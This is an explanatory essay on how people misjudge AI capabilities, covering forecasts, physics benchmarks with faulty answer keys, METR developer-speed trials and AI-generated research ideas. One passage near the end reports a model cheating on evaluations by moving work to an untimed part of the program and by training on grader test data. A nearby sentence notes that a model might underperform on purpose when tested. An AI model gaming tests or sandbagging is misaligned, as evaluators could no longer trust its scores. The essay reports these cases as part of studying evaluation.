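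The same people were too optimistic about other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected far more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air by then. A general distrust of new technology therefore does not explain their caution about AI.

Fixation on flaws may not explain the underestimates either. The participants made their forecasts in 2022, when few people used language models every day, and the institute did not ask whether they had been thinking of the models' mistakes. The experts should have known the models' flaws best, yet they made more accurate forecasts on all four questions. Informed people in the tournament underestimated progress, but this general misjudgment has no clear link to surface flaws.

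Forecasters have also sometimes been too optimistic about AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed 69 resolved questions from forecasts that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. When those forecasts were too optimistic, they tended to be much too optimistic. In the 2022 tournament, extending the existing trend did better than the typical individual forecaster, so a trend line is a useful check on impressions that AI is speeding up or stalling.

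### Right answers that experts marked wrong

People can also underrate a model because their own answer is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less, and people in neighbouring fields much longer. The researchers rewrote the questions so that each had a numerical answer that was hard to guess, then compared each AI system's answer with the specialist's.

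GPT-6 Astra, with web access, solved 49 of the 50 for less than $3 each on average. It seemed at first to have failed several more, but when the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In every such case, the corrected solution matched Astra's answer.

The model's answers had no visible defect. They disagreed with an expert, and people normally take that as a sign that the model is wrong. This is a reasonable assumption when experts are more accurate than the model. Suppose an expert errs on 5% of problems and a model on 30%, and that they never err on the same problem. When they disagree, the model is at fault 30 times out of 35. If the model's error rate falls to 2%, the expert is at fault five times out of seven. A habit that was sound a year earlier would then give the wrong verdict most of the time. (The error rates are invented.)

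The score measures performance only on calculations with a definite answer, and each system had one attempt. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, AI systems still choose uninteresting problems and do not readily change direction when a problem proves too hard, though the researchers could not quantify this.

#### A correct answer in the wrong form

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists checked six widely used benchmarks and sorted apparent failures into real model errors, automated grader errors, and faults in the question or its official answer. On the three benchmarks with questions from public sources, only 4 of the 152 cases they examined were real model errors.

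Some of these mistakes did come from the surface. One problem asks for the tension in a rope around three balls that support a fourth, each with weight P. GPT-5.6 Sol gave P/(3√6), while the official answer was (√6/18)P. The two are equal, since

P/(3√6) = √6P/(3 × 6) = (√6/18)P

but the automated grader compared the way the expressions were written and gave no credit. A difference in form made the model look unable to solve a problem that it had solved.

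After the physicists corrected such faults and removed questions they could not rely on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Its score on CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, rose from 32.3% to 87.5%. These comparisons exaggerate the effect somewhat because the questions changed. Only 116 of the 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam remained. On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions where the grader had marked every attempt wrong, so they would not have found wrong answers that it had accepted.

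Ansari and colleagues began the audit because the published benchmark scores seemed too low to physicists who used the models daily. That counts against the idea that heavy users always underrate AI.

### When experts expect too much

In METR's best-known trial, from 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with it. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes, compared with the roughly 48 minutes implied by the developers' estimate.

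The developers had misjudged their own speed, which is different from misjudging what a model can do. Surface flaws did not cause the error, since they would normally make a tool seem less useful. AI can produce code within seconds, and a developer may notice this more than the minutes spent correcting it. METR later reviewed AI code and found that even working changes needed repairs, which suggests that some of the developers' time went to repairs.

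METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools and 57 developers. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten who had taken part before and 4% less for the others, though chance could explain both results. METR believes the real gains were larger, because between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. The slowdown found in 2025 is therefore probably out of date, but nobody has shown that people have become better at judging their own speed.

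When METR (2026) surveyed people about using AI at work, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, and typical estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR suggests this is because they remembered the earlier trial. If so, learning about a bias can change what people report, though their lower figures may still be wrong.

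Researchers have made a similar mistake in judging AI research ideas. In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford, specialists in language technology rated ideas from an AI model as more novel than ideas from other specialists. In the team's second study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea from either a person or the model. Other specialists then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. Ratings fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones, which removed the model's lead.

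Layout and telltale signs of AI writing cannot easily explain the first ratings, because Si and colleagues had put all the ideas into the same style. The reviewers seem to have overrated the promise of the AI ideas. Reviewers of a written idea see only its surface, since nobody can check the hard part until someone runs the experiment. The study used an old model, so we can infer little about current systems from the size of the gap.

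### Evidence that depends less on impressions

Reading the full record of a model's attempt shows why it failed or succeeded, which a score does not. Anthropic's records of its Mythos Preview tests showed that the model had cheated in two ways. In one task, it moved the work to an untimed part of the program. In another, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded these attempts, which could have led it to overestimate the model. It also discovered that its own software had been limiting some models to a fifth of the text they could handle. This could have made them seem less capable than they were, so Anthropic reran the earlier tests.

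A failure that persists when people try hard to prevent it is much better evidence of a real limit than a list of bad answers. In biological research, experts found that Mythos 5.1 had few truly new ideas and planned experiments badly. Better prompts and tools helped somewhat, but gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". Firestone recommends this kind of test. Outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem but had too little time to let it run many experiments. It found four of the five key insights, and Anthropic rightly treats that as a minimum. A model might also perform below its ability when tested, by accident or on purpose, so a low score alone cannot prove that an ability is missing.

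Writing style matters little when a computer checks the result. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it in a language that a program can check line by line. The program accepts a proof only if it is correct and has no gaps, however wordy, ugly or elegant the writing is. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it does.

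Staff surveys could become more informative too. METR recommends more participants, neutral wording and a way to answer "very unlikely", or any percentage at all. A company could also ask for predictions that it can check later and score them with a standard formula:

score = (probability given − outcome)²

Here the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Someone who gives 40% to an event that happens scores 0.36, while someone who gives it 1% scores 0.98. In the Opus 4.6 survey, both answers fell into the same category. After a few rounds, the company would know which employees tend to expect too much or too little, and could weigh their opinions accordingly.

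These methods work best where success is easy to define. In its tests of Mythos 5.1, METR suspected that a large part of AI research gives much less feedback than the tasks at which the model excelled. For that part, companies still have to rely on people who have seen the model work, some of whom may judge it too much by its most recent mistake.
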